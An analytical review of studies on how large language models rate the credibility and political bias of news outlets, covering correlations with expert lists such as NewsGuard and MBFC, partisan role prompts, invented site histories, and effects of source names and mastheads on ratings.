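All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites, or 41 percent. On these sites, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, but the average correlation between a model and the expert list was only 0.50.

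### Ratings from a Democrat and a Republican

Yang and Menczer tested one change of wording, which was to give the model a Republican, Democratic or Independent identity in the system prompt. The Republican version added the sentence "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum". The request to rate the website's credibility stayed the same.

To measure political bias, they took 2,683 sites with a known left or right leaning and subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. A model favours the left if this difference is higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. With no political role assigned, seven of the nine models significantly favoured the left. Eight did so when assigned the role of a Democrat, and all nine favoured the right when assigned the role of a Republican. In the role of an Independent, four favoured the left and five had no significant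 bias.

On this measure, a model can look politically biased just because it spreads its ratings more widely or more narrowly than the experts do. Left-leaning sites in the data had higher expert ratings on average, so a model that exaggerated the experts' distinctions would seem to favour the left, and one that compressed them would seem to favour the right. With a correlation of about 0.5, a model's ratings would have to be spread roughly twice as widely as the experts' before it seemed to favour the left for this reason. The measure is therefore more likely to have understated liberal bias than overstated it.

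The roles changed both the order of the sites and the level of the ratings. Each model's default ratings had the highest rank correlation with its ratings as an Independent, followed by its ratings as a Democrat and then as a Republican.

This change is better explained by the models following the instruction than by instability. Real partisans disagree about news outlets, so a model that ignored the role would have failed to do what the prompt required. All nine models moved to the right when told to be Republicans, whereas an unstable model would drift in unpredictable directions. The added sentence changed the question's meaning, so the test provides little evidence about rewordings that preserve it.

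Ratings that change with an assigned political role are still a problem for anyone who wants to measure credibility, because the accuracy of a source such as Reuters doesn't depend on who asks about it. A chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could shift its ratings in the same way even if nobody asks for a partisan view. Yang and Menczer warn that such tailoring could worsen echo chambers. They compared the role-played ratings with those of experts, not with those of actual Democrats and Republicans, so it is unclear whether the models imitated partisans accurately or exaggerated their views.

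Models agreed with experts more when assigned the role of an Independent than when given no role, so the default setting isn't a neutral baseline either. Averaging the ratings from different roles improved agreement about as much as the Independent role did, but neither brought the models' ratings close to the experts'.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, provide a better test of stability. They asked three models either to "rate" a news outlet or to "give me your opinion" on it, in English and in German. The wording did not significantly affect how closely the answers matched MBFC's. The only effect of language on credibility ratings was that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was slightly more accurate in English. However, the models chose from a few labels such as "high" and "mixed", which could hide changes that a scale from 0 to 100 would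 show.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues also repeated every prompt ten times at temperature zero. GPT-OSS gave its most common answer 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 95 percent for Llama 3.3 and 98 percent for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Setting the temperature to zero evidently doesn't guarantee identical answers.

### The case for the ratings

The average correlation of 0.50 probably understates how well the models can judge credibility. In 2023, ChatGPT separated reliable from unreliable sites fairly well from their domain names alone. Errors in the experts' ratings also lower the correlation. Political bias accounts for part of the disagreement between the models and the experts, and a single sentence in the prompt can reduce it.

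The models' explanations also tend to mention things relevant to credibility. ChatGPT described low-rated sites as known for misleading or unverified content, and it recognized 41 of 53 satirical sites as satire. If models from three competing companies put thousands of outlets in nearly the same order, the simplest explanation is that the order reflects something real about the outlets. On this view, a credibility rating summarizes what informed people have written about a source, which most readers also rely on.

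This is a good argument that the ratings contain information about credibility, but a weaker one that they measure it, because a well-informed summary of reputation, a memorized expert rating or a preference for famous names could each produce similar results.

### Why the models agree

Suppose the models and the experts all measured the same thing, with unrelated errors. The correlation between two equally good models, 0.79, would then be their reliability. Under classical test theory, the models' correlation with the experts, 0.50, would equal √(0.79 × R), where R is the reliability of the expert list. R would then be about 0.32, which is implausibly low. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* cites figures from Lin and colleagues showing that NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings correlate at 0.81. The merged expert list does contain estimates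 for missing ratings, but they would have to be very poor to lower its reliability to 0.32.

The models must therefore have something in common that the expert ratings lack. A partial correlation gives an idea of how much. Among sites with the same expert rating, the correlation between two typical models would still be about

(0.79 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72.

This remaining agreement could come from shared mistakes or from real knowledge that the experts missed. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of outlets from overlapping training data. They note that the models often call highly rated sites "well-established", so one shared mistake may be rating sites higher for being well known. A researcher could test this by checking whether popular sites get higher ratings than less popular sites that experts rate the same.

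If the models do draw on the same texts, their nine ratings of a site provide much less evidence than nine independent ratings would. Averaging them would reduce the models' individual errors but not the shared ones. Yang and Menczer also warn that bad actors could set up fake review sites to influence the training data. This could skew several models' ratings in the same direction, and the agreement would make those ratings look more trustworthy.

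The training data may also include the expert ratings. ChatGPT cited MBFC in a handful of its explanations in 2023. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched their models' explanations for the names of rating organizations. GPT-OSS mentioned at least one of the sources used in the study in 1.8 percent of its explanations, most often MBFC. Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04 percent, and Mixtral never did. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 were trained on data that included expert ratings, and note that the lack of mentions doesn't rule this out for Mixtral.

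If MBFC's ratings were in a model's training data, comparing the model's ratings with MBFC's partly tests whether the model memorized them. A model that memorized them may still be useful as a convenient copy of the list. But people mostly need a model's ratings for outlets that experts haven't rated, and memorized ratings don't help with those.

### Sites without a rating

Refusals make it harder to judge how accurate a model is. Suppose one model rates 60 of 100 sites and classifies 54 of them correctly, but would classify only 20 of the other 40 correctly if it had to rate them. Its accuracy is 90 percent on the sites it rated, but would be 74 percent on all 100. A second model that rates all 100 sites and classifies 78 correctly would appear less accurate than the first, although it is more accurate on the full set.

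Yang and Menczer avoid this unfairness by comparing all nine models on the 3,077 sites that every model rated. Their main result therefore leaves out 59 percent of the list, including any site too obscure for at least one model to rate. It describes how well the models rate outlets that all nine recognize.

The models did slightly worse on these familiar sites, where one would expect them to do better. Their average correlation with experts was 0.50 on these sites, and about 0.54 when Yang and Menczer used every site that a given model had rated. The familiar sites may be more alike in credibility, which would lower the correlation even if the models judged them equally well. So there is no sign that choosing the common sites made the models look better. These figures don't show how the models would have done on the sites they refused to rate.

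When a model refuses to rate a site, a search product can show no score. It is more dangerous when a model has no information about a site and rates it anyway, as Llama 3.3 did with gooddaytemple.com. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports that Google's Gemma 3 rated the same site "medium" and described it as a Californian charity with a good record, a description Gemma had invented. Gemma also rated quantisophy.com "high" based on the career of an expert who does not exist, while MBFC rates the site low.

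A model that doesn't know a site can therefore rate it too low or too high. If most obscure sites on an expert list are bad, a model that marks down every unfamiliar name will agree with the experts quite well, but it will also penalize every honest new outlet. A model that invents a respectable history for unfamiliar sites will overrate them, which would help new sites that publish fabricated stories.

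### Bangladesh, Germany and the United States

*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) repeated the audit on the 20 most popular outlets in Bangladesh, with nine models and almost the same prompt. The results were similar, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.45 between models and experts.

But the study is too weak to confirm the earlier result. Its 32 experts were mostly young people who had studied journalism or media, and many of them didn't know the outlets. For Amardesh, 73 percent answered "unknown", so its score comes from only eight or nine people. The experts' average scores all lay between 0.60 and 1.00, which leaves little variation for a model to match. Prama and Islam report that every correlation was significant at the 0.001 level, but with 20 outlets a coefficient of 0.45 would have a p-value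 of about 0.05. Their charts also plot the models' −1 answers as if they were scores. If the correlations included these answers too, the analysis counted not knowing an outlet as giving it the lowest possible credibility.

Prama and Islam also report that most of the models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League over those aligned with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But their experts classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent and none as aligned with the Nationalist Party. The comparison therefore depends on the models' own political labels, which often differed from the experts'.

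Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much higher agreement for 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table shows their results alongside those of the other studies.

| Study | Outlets | Expert standard | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer, ChatGPT | 7,282 | Merged list | 0.54 |
| Yang and Menczer, nine models | 3,077 | Merged list | 0.50 (average) |
| Prama and Islam, nine models | 20, Bangladesh | 32 respondents | 0.45 (average) |
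| Wenzel Neves and colleagues, three models | 27, United States | MBFC | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Wenzel Neves and colleagues, three models | 20, Germany | MBFC | 0.86 to 0.93 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.50 and 0.80, because with 27 outlets, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.91. The choice of outlets is a better explanation. Wenzel Neves and colleagues took theirs from opinion surveys, which ask about outlets the public is likely to know, whereas Yang and Menczer's list includes thousands of minor sites. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also averaged 40 answers for each outlet, which removes some noise, and compared the averages with MBFC alone. ChatGPT had also agreed better with MBFC than with the merged list.

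The American results also show that the models weren't simply repeating public opinion. Their ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of Democrats in a survey, and at −0.24 to −0.01 with those of Republicans. MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.72 with the Democrats' and −0.47 with the Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem left-leaning because they follow experts, who agree more with the left. That can't explain the bias Yang and Menczer found, since they subtracted the expert ratings first. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) also points to a bias beyond the experts' own, because the models it tested tended to class right-leaning outlets as unreliable when NewsGuard did not.

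### Whether newer models agree better with experts

The highest correlations in the table come from the most recent study, but the age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the studies. Mixtral 8x7B dates from December 2023 and is older than most of the models in Yang and Menczer's audit, yet it reached 0.84 on the American outlets, the best result of the three. The newer GPT-OSS reached 0.80.

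Yang and Menczer found no clear progress either. ChatGPT's correlation of 0.54 in 2023 matches the average for the nine later models on the sites each one rated. Within model families, larger models didn't consistently agree more with experts. Reasoning can't supply facts about an outlet that a model never learned, and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering, had no advantage.

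Results for models from 2026 are scarce and hard to compare. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sorting 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. It got 56 percent right, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Half of the sites appeared after Llama 3.3's release in December 2024, which makes this a much harder test than rating famous newspapers. On the study's full set of 300 sites, with up to five articles from each, GPT-5.5 got 59 percent right. The researchers say this is in line with Yang and Menczer's result, but that was a rank correlation of 0.50, which can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 0.59.

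A high correlation on a few outlets is weak evidence about newer models. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 with MBFC, but for only eight news brands, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to almost 1. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) found that automated judges built around experts' standards beat unadapted frontier models on every measure of source quality. This suggests even strong models don't apply those standards by default, at least when judging the sources of AI-written news reports.

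None of these studies repeats the audit of 7,523 sites with current models, which would be the most direct test of progress. A repeat would need new expert ratings, because Lin and colleagues published their list in 2023 and a model would score lower against it for correctly reflecting how an outlet has changed since then.

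## Models and people judge the same news outlets

Yang and Menczer gave their models only a domain name. A model that can also read an outlet's pages might assess the journalism instead of recalling the outlet's reputation. Edoardo Loru and colleagues investigated this in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, published in the journal PNAS in October 2025. They also had people and a model follow the same rating procedure.

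### Judging outlets from their home pages

The researchers started with 7,715 English-language outlets that NewsGuard had rated, downloaded the home pages they could reach and stripped out scripts and menus. Six models then labelled each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable": Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers told the models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage" and didn't define reliability in the prompt, which appears in *Decoding AI Judgment*, an earlier version of the study (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). All six models returned usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

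The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They matched less often for the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly rated 32 percent as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. Loru and colleagues suggest that a home page doesn't show everything NewsGuard checks, such as how an outlet corrects its errors.

Wrongly flagging a third of reliable outlets would matter more in practice than in this sample, where nearly half the outlets are unreliable. Suppose a model flags 95 percent of unreliable outlets and 32 percent of reliable ones. In this sample, about 73 percent of the outlets it flagged would be unreliable. If only one outlet in five were unreliable, that figure would drop to 43 percent.

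MBFC had also rated 916 of the outlets. The models often labelled more than 90 percent of its low-credibility outlets unreliable and more than 90 percent of its high-credibility outlets reliable. They disagreed more about the medium-credibility outlets, of which GPT-4o mini called 75 percent unreliable, Llama 4 Maverick 77 percent, and Gemini about half. The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on clear-cut cues in the text. But a medium-credibility outlet has no correct label when the only options are "reliable" and "unreliable". GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also flagged reliable outlets as unreliable most often, so they may apply a stricter cut-off than Gemini. In that case, all three models could rank the outlets in much the same order.

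The errors also differed by an outlet's political leaning. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's reliability and political labels, and averaged the error rates over 10,000 draws. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models wrongly flagged right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers think this happens because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training data, which leads models to confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language. They don't attribute it to a partisan preference.

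The size of this gap is uncertain. The smallest group contained only 40 outlets, and drawing from it 10,000 times adds no new information. NewsGuard's "reliable" label also covers every score from 60 to 100. If the right-leaning outlets in that group tend to score closer to 60, a strict model would flag more of them even if it had no political bias. Comparing outlets with equal NewsGuard scores would remove this problem. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert ratings and still found that most models favoured the left, so some real bias is likely.

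### The address without the page

In a second test, the researchers replaced the home page with the outlet's web address. They report the results as F1 scores. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

| Model | Address only | Home page |
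|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT | 0.77 | 0.79 |

A program that gave all 2,286 outlets the same label would get an F1 score of 0.65 or 0.68, depending on the label. The address alone accounts for more than half of Gemini's improvement over that baseline and more than four-fifths of GPT's.

The models can therefore reach much of their agreement with NewsGuard without reading anything the outlet published. Gemini's higher score with the page suggests that it uses some of the text when it has it. But a home page usually displays the outlet's name, so a model can still recall the outlet's reputation, even if the prompt tells it to judge only the contents. Separating the influence of the text from that of the reputation requires testing the same text with the name removed or changed.

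The political pattern also seems to depend partly on recall. In the earlier version, Loru and colleagues report that models flagged right-leaning outlets more often even when they were given no home page, so the pages' wording can't be the only cause.

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, made a similar comparison with older models. They asked each model to rate outlets' factual reporting as low, mixed or high, first from the name alone and then with summaries of recent articles. The best model, Llama 3 70B, matched MBFC's labels for 56.5 percent of outlets from the name alone and 68 percent with the summaries.

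These two figures are hard to compare because the tests apparently used different mixes of outlets. Always answering "high" would have scored 57.1 percent on the first test, which is better than Llama did. The published results for the second test fit a set of about 100 outlets split evenly between the three labels, where always answering "high" would score about 33 percent. Averaging Llama's accuracy across the three labels gives 61 percent from the name and 68 percent with the articles, so the articles helped, but by less than the difference between the raw figures.

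### Fifty people and a team of Gemini agents

To compare the models with people, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility. Each participant ranked the five criteria they considered most important from a list of six: factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Participants then visited six Italian news sites and read up to two articles on each. They scored each site from 1 to 5 on their chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. A session took 15 to 20 minutes, so participants spent at most about three minutes on each site.

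A chain of agents did the same job. Each agent was a copy of the model Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. One agent ranked the criteria, and two collected the home page and up to two articles. Five more scored one criterion each, and a final agent used their reports to judge the outlet reliable or unreliable.

The agents and the people judged 27 of the same outlets. The agents identified every outlet that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but also flagged many reliable ones as unreliable. They flagged 77 percent of the outlets that the people considered reliable, but this disagreement is hardly evidence against the agents, because the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

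Nearly all people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put ownership transparency among their top three criteria, whereas people often ranked it last or left it out. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing than the agents did. The agents' priorities were closer to those of professional fact-checkers, who investigate who is behind a site.

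Each group ranked the criteria by importance before rating any outlet, so the final agent may have based its verdicts on something else. A researcher could test this by changing the score for one criterion, such as ownership, and checking whether the verdict changes. The agents' rankings were more uniform than the people's, as expected when one model answers repeatedly and 50 people answer once each.

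A separate problem with the numerical scores is that the people's and agents' scales for manipulative language ran in opposite directions. The people's scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). In the agents' prompt, printed in the earlier version of the study, 1 stood for manipulative language and 5 for neutral language. Anyone who compared the two sets of scores without reversing one of them would find disagreement where there was none. The agents were also asked "to what extent" a site used manipulative language, which suggests that a high number means "a lot". If the agent followed that wording instead of the scale's labels, its score would have misled the final agent.

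### Matching answers and different processes

Loru and colleagues argue that models can match expert ratings without judging sites the way experts do. They say a person applies standards to what a site publishes, while a model may reproduce statistical associations between words and reputations. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. They are more cautious in the PNAS version than in the earlier one, where they stated as fact that models rely on statistical reasoning without awareness or abstraction.

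The paper's main evidence about how the models chose labels comes from keywords. Along with each label, a model listed words that justified it, words from the page that had supposedly determined it, and words that summarized the page. The justifications often mentioned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable outlets, and sensationalism and conspiracy for unreliable ones. The words that had supposedly determined an "unreliable" label included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The summary words for reliable and unreliable outlets overlapped much more, which suggests that both cover similar topics.

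Such lists show which words accompany which labels, but not what caused the label. The output format put the rating first, as in Yang and Menczer's prompt, so a model may have chosen keywords that made its label look reasonable. The researchers also found that a few keywords were very common and most were rare. They take this as a sign of a core set of markers, but acknowledge that ordinary language has the same pattern. Almost any process would therefore produce it. A better test would be to delete "deep state" from a page and see whether the label changed. Another approach is to look inside the model, as Lu, Song and Wang (2025) do in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*.

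The comparison with people doesn't establish a difference in process, because both people and Gemini ranked factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues say this ranking likely reflects comprehension and deliberation in people, but they attribute it to learned associations in Gemini. They may be right, but the matching answers aren't evidence for it. Where the answers differed, people favoured tone and style, which the researchers describe as surface cues.

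Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the study, later developed the argument with other colleagues in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They list seven differences between people and models, including experience, causal reasoning and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They also say that epistemia "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned", so by their definition no test of accuracy could count against it. Epistemia is then a claim about what models are, and someone could accept it and still find a model's credibility ratings valid for a particular use.

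Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning that fluent text can pass for knowledge, but object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human who has all the support of a society and its institutions with a model that lacks its prompts, search tools and users. People also reason badly on their own, and become reliable largely through written records, replication and review by others. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, which perceives nothing, because they control how it is used and check the results. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore assess the whole practice in which people use a model.

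The experiment in Rome supports this point. Fifty people working without institutional support matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance, while NewsGuard itself relies on several editors and gives the site a right of reply. But astronomers trust telescopes because they have tested them on objects whose properties they know. The telescope analogy therefore sets a demanding standard for credibility ratings, which need the same kind of test.

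### When a recalled reputation is good enough

Most readers rate a source by its reputation, which is reasonable. Fact-checkers do this deliberately when they leave an unfamiliar site to look up what others say about it, a technique called lateral reading. In this respect, a model that rates an outlet by its reputation is closer to a fact-checker than a model that uses only the home page, which the outlet wrote itself.

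A fact-checker can see who made each statement about an outlet and when, but a model recalls a reputation without dates or sources. That reputation may belong to a different organization, as with aldf.com, and the model may have nothing to recall about a new outlet. Mujahid and colleagues found that models performed better on popular and American outlets, which training data presumably covers in more depth.

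Scores that have passed a test on similar outlets may be enough for a researcher who wants to sort thousands of well-known outlets, however the model produced them. But the process matters when conditions change. For example, a content farm (a business that mass-produces cheap articles) might buy the domain name of a respected local newspaper that has closed. A model that relies on reputation will keep rating the site highly. A model that relies on tone may do so too if the new owner publishes invented stories in neutral prose. Only checking the stories would expose the change. A user who knows which process a model relies on can predict such failures, but can't predict them from the model's accuracy on last year's outlets.

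The rating process also matters to the outlets. When NewsGuard asks for comment, an editor can point to the outlet's published corrections policy. It is harder to respond to a model's keyword, such as "sensationalism", particularly if that word had no influence on the label. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper on how trustworthy information reaches citizens, defends this kind of dispute among human intermediaries and warns against centralized systems that treat AI as a superior judge.

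### Rating one criterion at a time

Narrower questions make a rating easier to check, and they can also extract more of the relevant information in a model. Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly how factual an outlet's reporting was, and 51 percent of its labels matched MBFC's. They then asked it 18 narrower questions about each outlet, such as its stance on climate change and the quality of its reporting, and trained a simple classifier on the answers. The classifier's labels matched MBFC's 80.6 percent of the time, although GPT-3.5 still had only the outlet's name. Part of the gain came from training on MBFC's labels, which fitted the classifier to the boundaries between MBFC's categories. But GPT-3.5 evidently had far more relevant information than its direct ratings showed.

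Some criteria are easier to agree on than others. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) compared eight models with a panel of experienced editors at the European Broadcasting Union on 30 articles, using four criteria for editorial value rather than credibility. The reliability of the editors' average scores was 0.94 for in-depth analysis and 0.89 for cross-border relevance, but 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for forward-looking coverage. The models also agreed more closely with the editors on the first two.

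These figures, a form of the intraclass correlation, measure the reliability of many editors' average score, which is much more stable than one editor's score. If ten editors produced an average with a reliability of 0.75, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.23. One editor's average scores ranged from 0.18 to 1.89 across the criteria, while another's were mostly above 3. A model could therefore disagree with any one editor about as much as the editors disagree with each other.

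The criteria in Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, are closer to credibility. GPT-4o and three human annotators answered questions about 352 Italian news articles, including whether an article attacked a person or group, how biased it was and how sensational its tone was. The researchers removed the publishers' and authors' names so that these couldn't influence the annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

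κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90 percent of articles and would agree on 80 percent by chance, kappa is 0.5.

| Criterion | Possible answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a person or group | 2 | 0.71 |
| Bias | 4 | 0.21 |
| Bias, answers merged | 2 | 0.48 |
| Sensational language | 4 | 0.17 |
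| Sensational language, answers merged | 2 | 0.55 |

These values exclude articles on which the human annotators disagreed with each other, so agreement on a typical article would probably be lower. The criteria also don't cover whether an article is true, whereas NewsGuard gives more points for not publishing false content than for anything else. A false article could therefore still be rated as calm and balanced.

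Merging the answers into two options raised kappa because GPT-4o and the annotators often differed by a single step. The annotators called the tone of 188 articles "neutral". GPT-4o called 82 of these "neutral" and 96 "quite neutral". With only two options, those 96 disagreements disappear. Pratelli and colleagues present the two-answer version as an improvement, which it is for someone who needs a yes or no. But it hides that GPT-4o consistently saw more sensationalism than the annotators did.

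A two-way label loses even more information when it replaces a score from 0 to 100. If one model gives four outlets 5, 40, 70 and 95, and another gives them 58, 59, 61 and 62, a cut-off of 60 produces the same four labels for both models, so they agree equally well with NewsGuard's labels. The 85 to 97 percent agreement in Loru and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show whether a difference of 20 points means the same thing at 30 as at 70, or whether it means anything at all. GPT-4o and the annotators in Pratelli and colleagues' study used a four-step scale differently, so models and experts are unlikely to use a 101-point scale in the same way.

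## The same text under different source names

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) rate the same texts under different authors' names. They first asked each model for the right position on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

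The same four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to a person; a person from France, China or the US; an unspecified language model; or one of the four models, along with its country of origin.

The models rated their agreement with each statement from 0.00 (complete disagreement) to 1.00 (complete agreement). Agreeing with a position is different from judging its source credible, so the effect sizes don't apply to credibility ratings. The experiment can still show how a source's name changes a model's answer to an otherwise identical question.

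### A person from China

With no named author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of writer and rater. This is unsurprising, since each text gave the writing model's own answer about the right position. Agreement this high leaves little room for a respected name to raise a rating, so the experiment detects negative effects better than positive ones. The table gives shifts in percentage points, compared with no named author.

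| Stated author | Topics | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A person | All | o3-mini +0.67, slightly lower in the other three |
| A language model | All | o3-mini +0.60, Grok 2 −0.34, DeepSeek −0.53, Mistral −0.85 |
| The rating model itself | All | o3-mini slightly higher, the other three lower |
| A person from China | All | Lower in all four models, DeepSeek −6.18 |
| A person from China | Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza | o3-mini −2.64, Mistral −4.51, Grok 2 −14.22, DeepSeek −24.43 |
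| A person from China | Gaza only | DeepSeek +1.17, Mistral +0.90 |
| A person from the US | Gaza only | DeepSeek −1.47, Mistral −1.78 |

Across all topics, agreement was lower for Chinese authors than for French or American ones. The three geopolitical topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop (24.43/8 is about 3.05, out of 6.18).

Mistral's shift of −4.51 was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller shift was. Germani and Spitale used a test that treats the two sets of ratings as unrelated, even though both cover the same statements. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

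Some individual ratings also changed much more than the average. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its rating of a statement supporting Ukraine fell from 0.95 to 0.15. An average drop of 24.43 points could come from drops of 85 points on about 29 percent of the statements and no change on the rest.

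Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's views, and judge the statement from that expected point of view. DeepSeek's reasoning on the Taiwan statement supports this, since it included the claim that a Chinese person should be expected to endorse the One-China principle. The explanation also fits Grok 2's scores for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare, which were 0.95 when the statement came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA". General distrust of Chinese people would explain neither that result nor the absence of any visible effect on environmental topics.

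If the explanation is right, the name led the model to judge whether the statement suited its author instead of whether it was right, which is more than a change in how strictly it rated. A model that rates news claims could do the same, and score a surprising report from a partisan outlet by how typical it is of that outlet.

### Respected mastheads and bad sourcing

*Brand-as-Memory* addresses credibility more directly. It tested seven vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, on screenshots of news articles, and varied the masthead, the outlet's name at the top of the page. Four of the outlets had high reputations (the New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC) and four had low ones (the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, the Sun and the National Enquirer).

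Six non-political articles each had two versions with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language.

The researchers asked the model "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". The result is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Zero means the two are equally likely. The researchers had also tried a rating from 1 to 7, but dropped it as "degenerate", which usually means the answers hardly varied. The table shows the results for their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the equivalent probability of "Yes" in brackets.

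| | Well-sourced article | Badly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| High-reputation outlet | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Low-reputation outlet | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

The override ratio is the effect of the masthead divided by the effect of the sourcing. The high-reputation outlets average 3.225 and the others −2.605, a difference of 5.83. The well-sourced articles average 1.935 and the others −1.315, a difference of 3.25. The ratio is therefore 1.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.36. Across the seven models, it ranges from 0.44 to 3.44 and is above 1 in five.

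The ratio depends on the materials as well as the model. It would have been lower if the outlets had been closer in reputation or the bad articles had been worse sourced. The page layout may also have contributed, because the high-reputation outlets appeared in a broadsheet design and the others in a tabloid one. Ratings of the two designs without any masthead differed by about 1 on the log-odds scale.

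A more basic objection is that the question was about the news source, so a model that relied mainly on the masthead was doing what it was asked to do. When asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the model gave answers that depended heavily on the sourcing and hardly at all on the masthead, so it could tell good sourcing from bad.

The wording of the credibility question also affected the ratings. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated outlets was 10.92 with the original wording, but only 3.30 to 4.58 with four alternatives. The average rank agreement between wordings was 0.77.

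The choice of outlets also inflates the correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings. The reported confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. With only eight outlets, a model that separated the four high-reputation outlets from the four low-reputation ones and ordered each group at random would still average a correlation of 0.76. Within the low-reputation group, Qwen rated the Daily Mail highest and the Sun third, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check put the Sun first and the Daily Mail third.

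### Telling a model to ignore the name

*Brand-as-Memory* also tested Qwen with an instruction to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet had published it. The override ratio, which divides the effect of the outlet by the effect of the sourcing, fell from 1.79 to 0.05. It fell because the gap between high- and low-reputation outlets with badly sourced articles shrank from 5.79 to 0.65, while the effect of sourcing within an outlet grew from 3.29 to 8.02.

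The instruction also made the model's ratings much lower. A badly sourced article under a respected outlet's name went from +1.58 to −6.67, which is lower than the same kind of article had scored under a low-reputation outlet's name without the instruction. A well-sourced article under a respected outlet's name would now score about +1.35 instead of +4.87. Adding this instruction to a working system would therefore require a new cut-off.

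Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had much less success with a similar instruction. Using a dataset of 3,855 events, they gave 12 models three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Hiding the outlets' names changed the choices. When the names were swapped, the models chose right-leaning articles more often if they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes strengthened it.

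The two instructions may have worked differently because only one gave the model something else to judge by. Qwen was told to weigh the evidence, and the researchers had deliberately included a clear difference in evidence. Khan and colleagues told their models only what to avoid, and used real articles that may have been about equally well sourced. The models and tasks also differed, so a fair comparison would need to test both instructions on the same articles.

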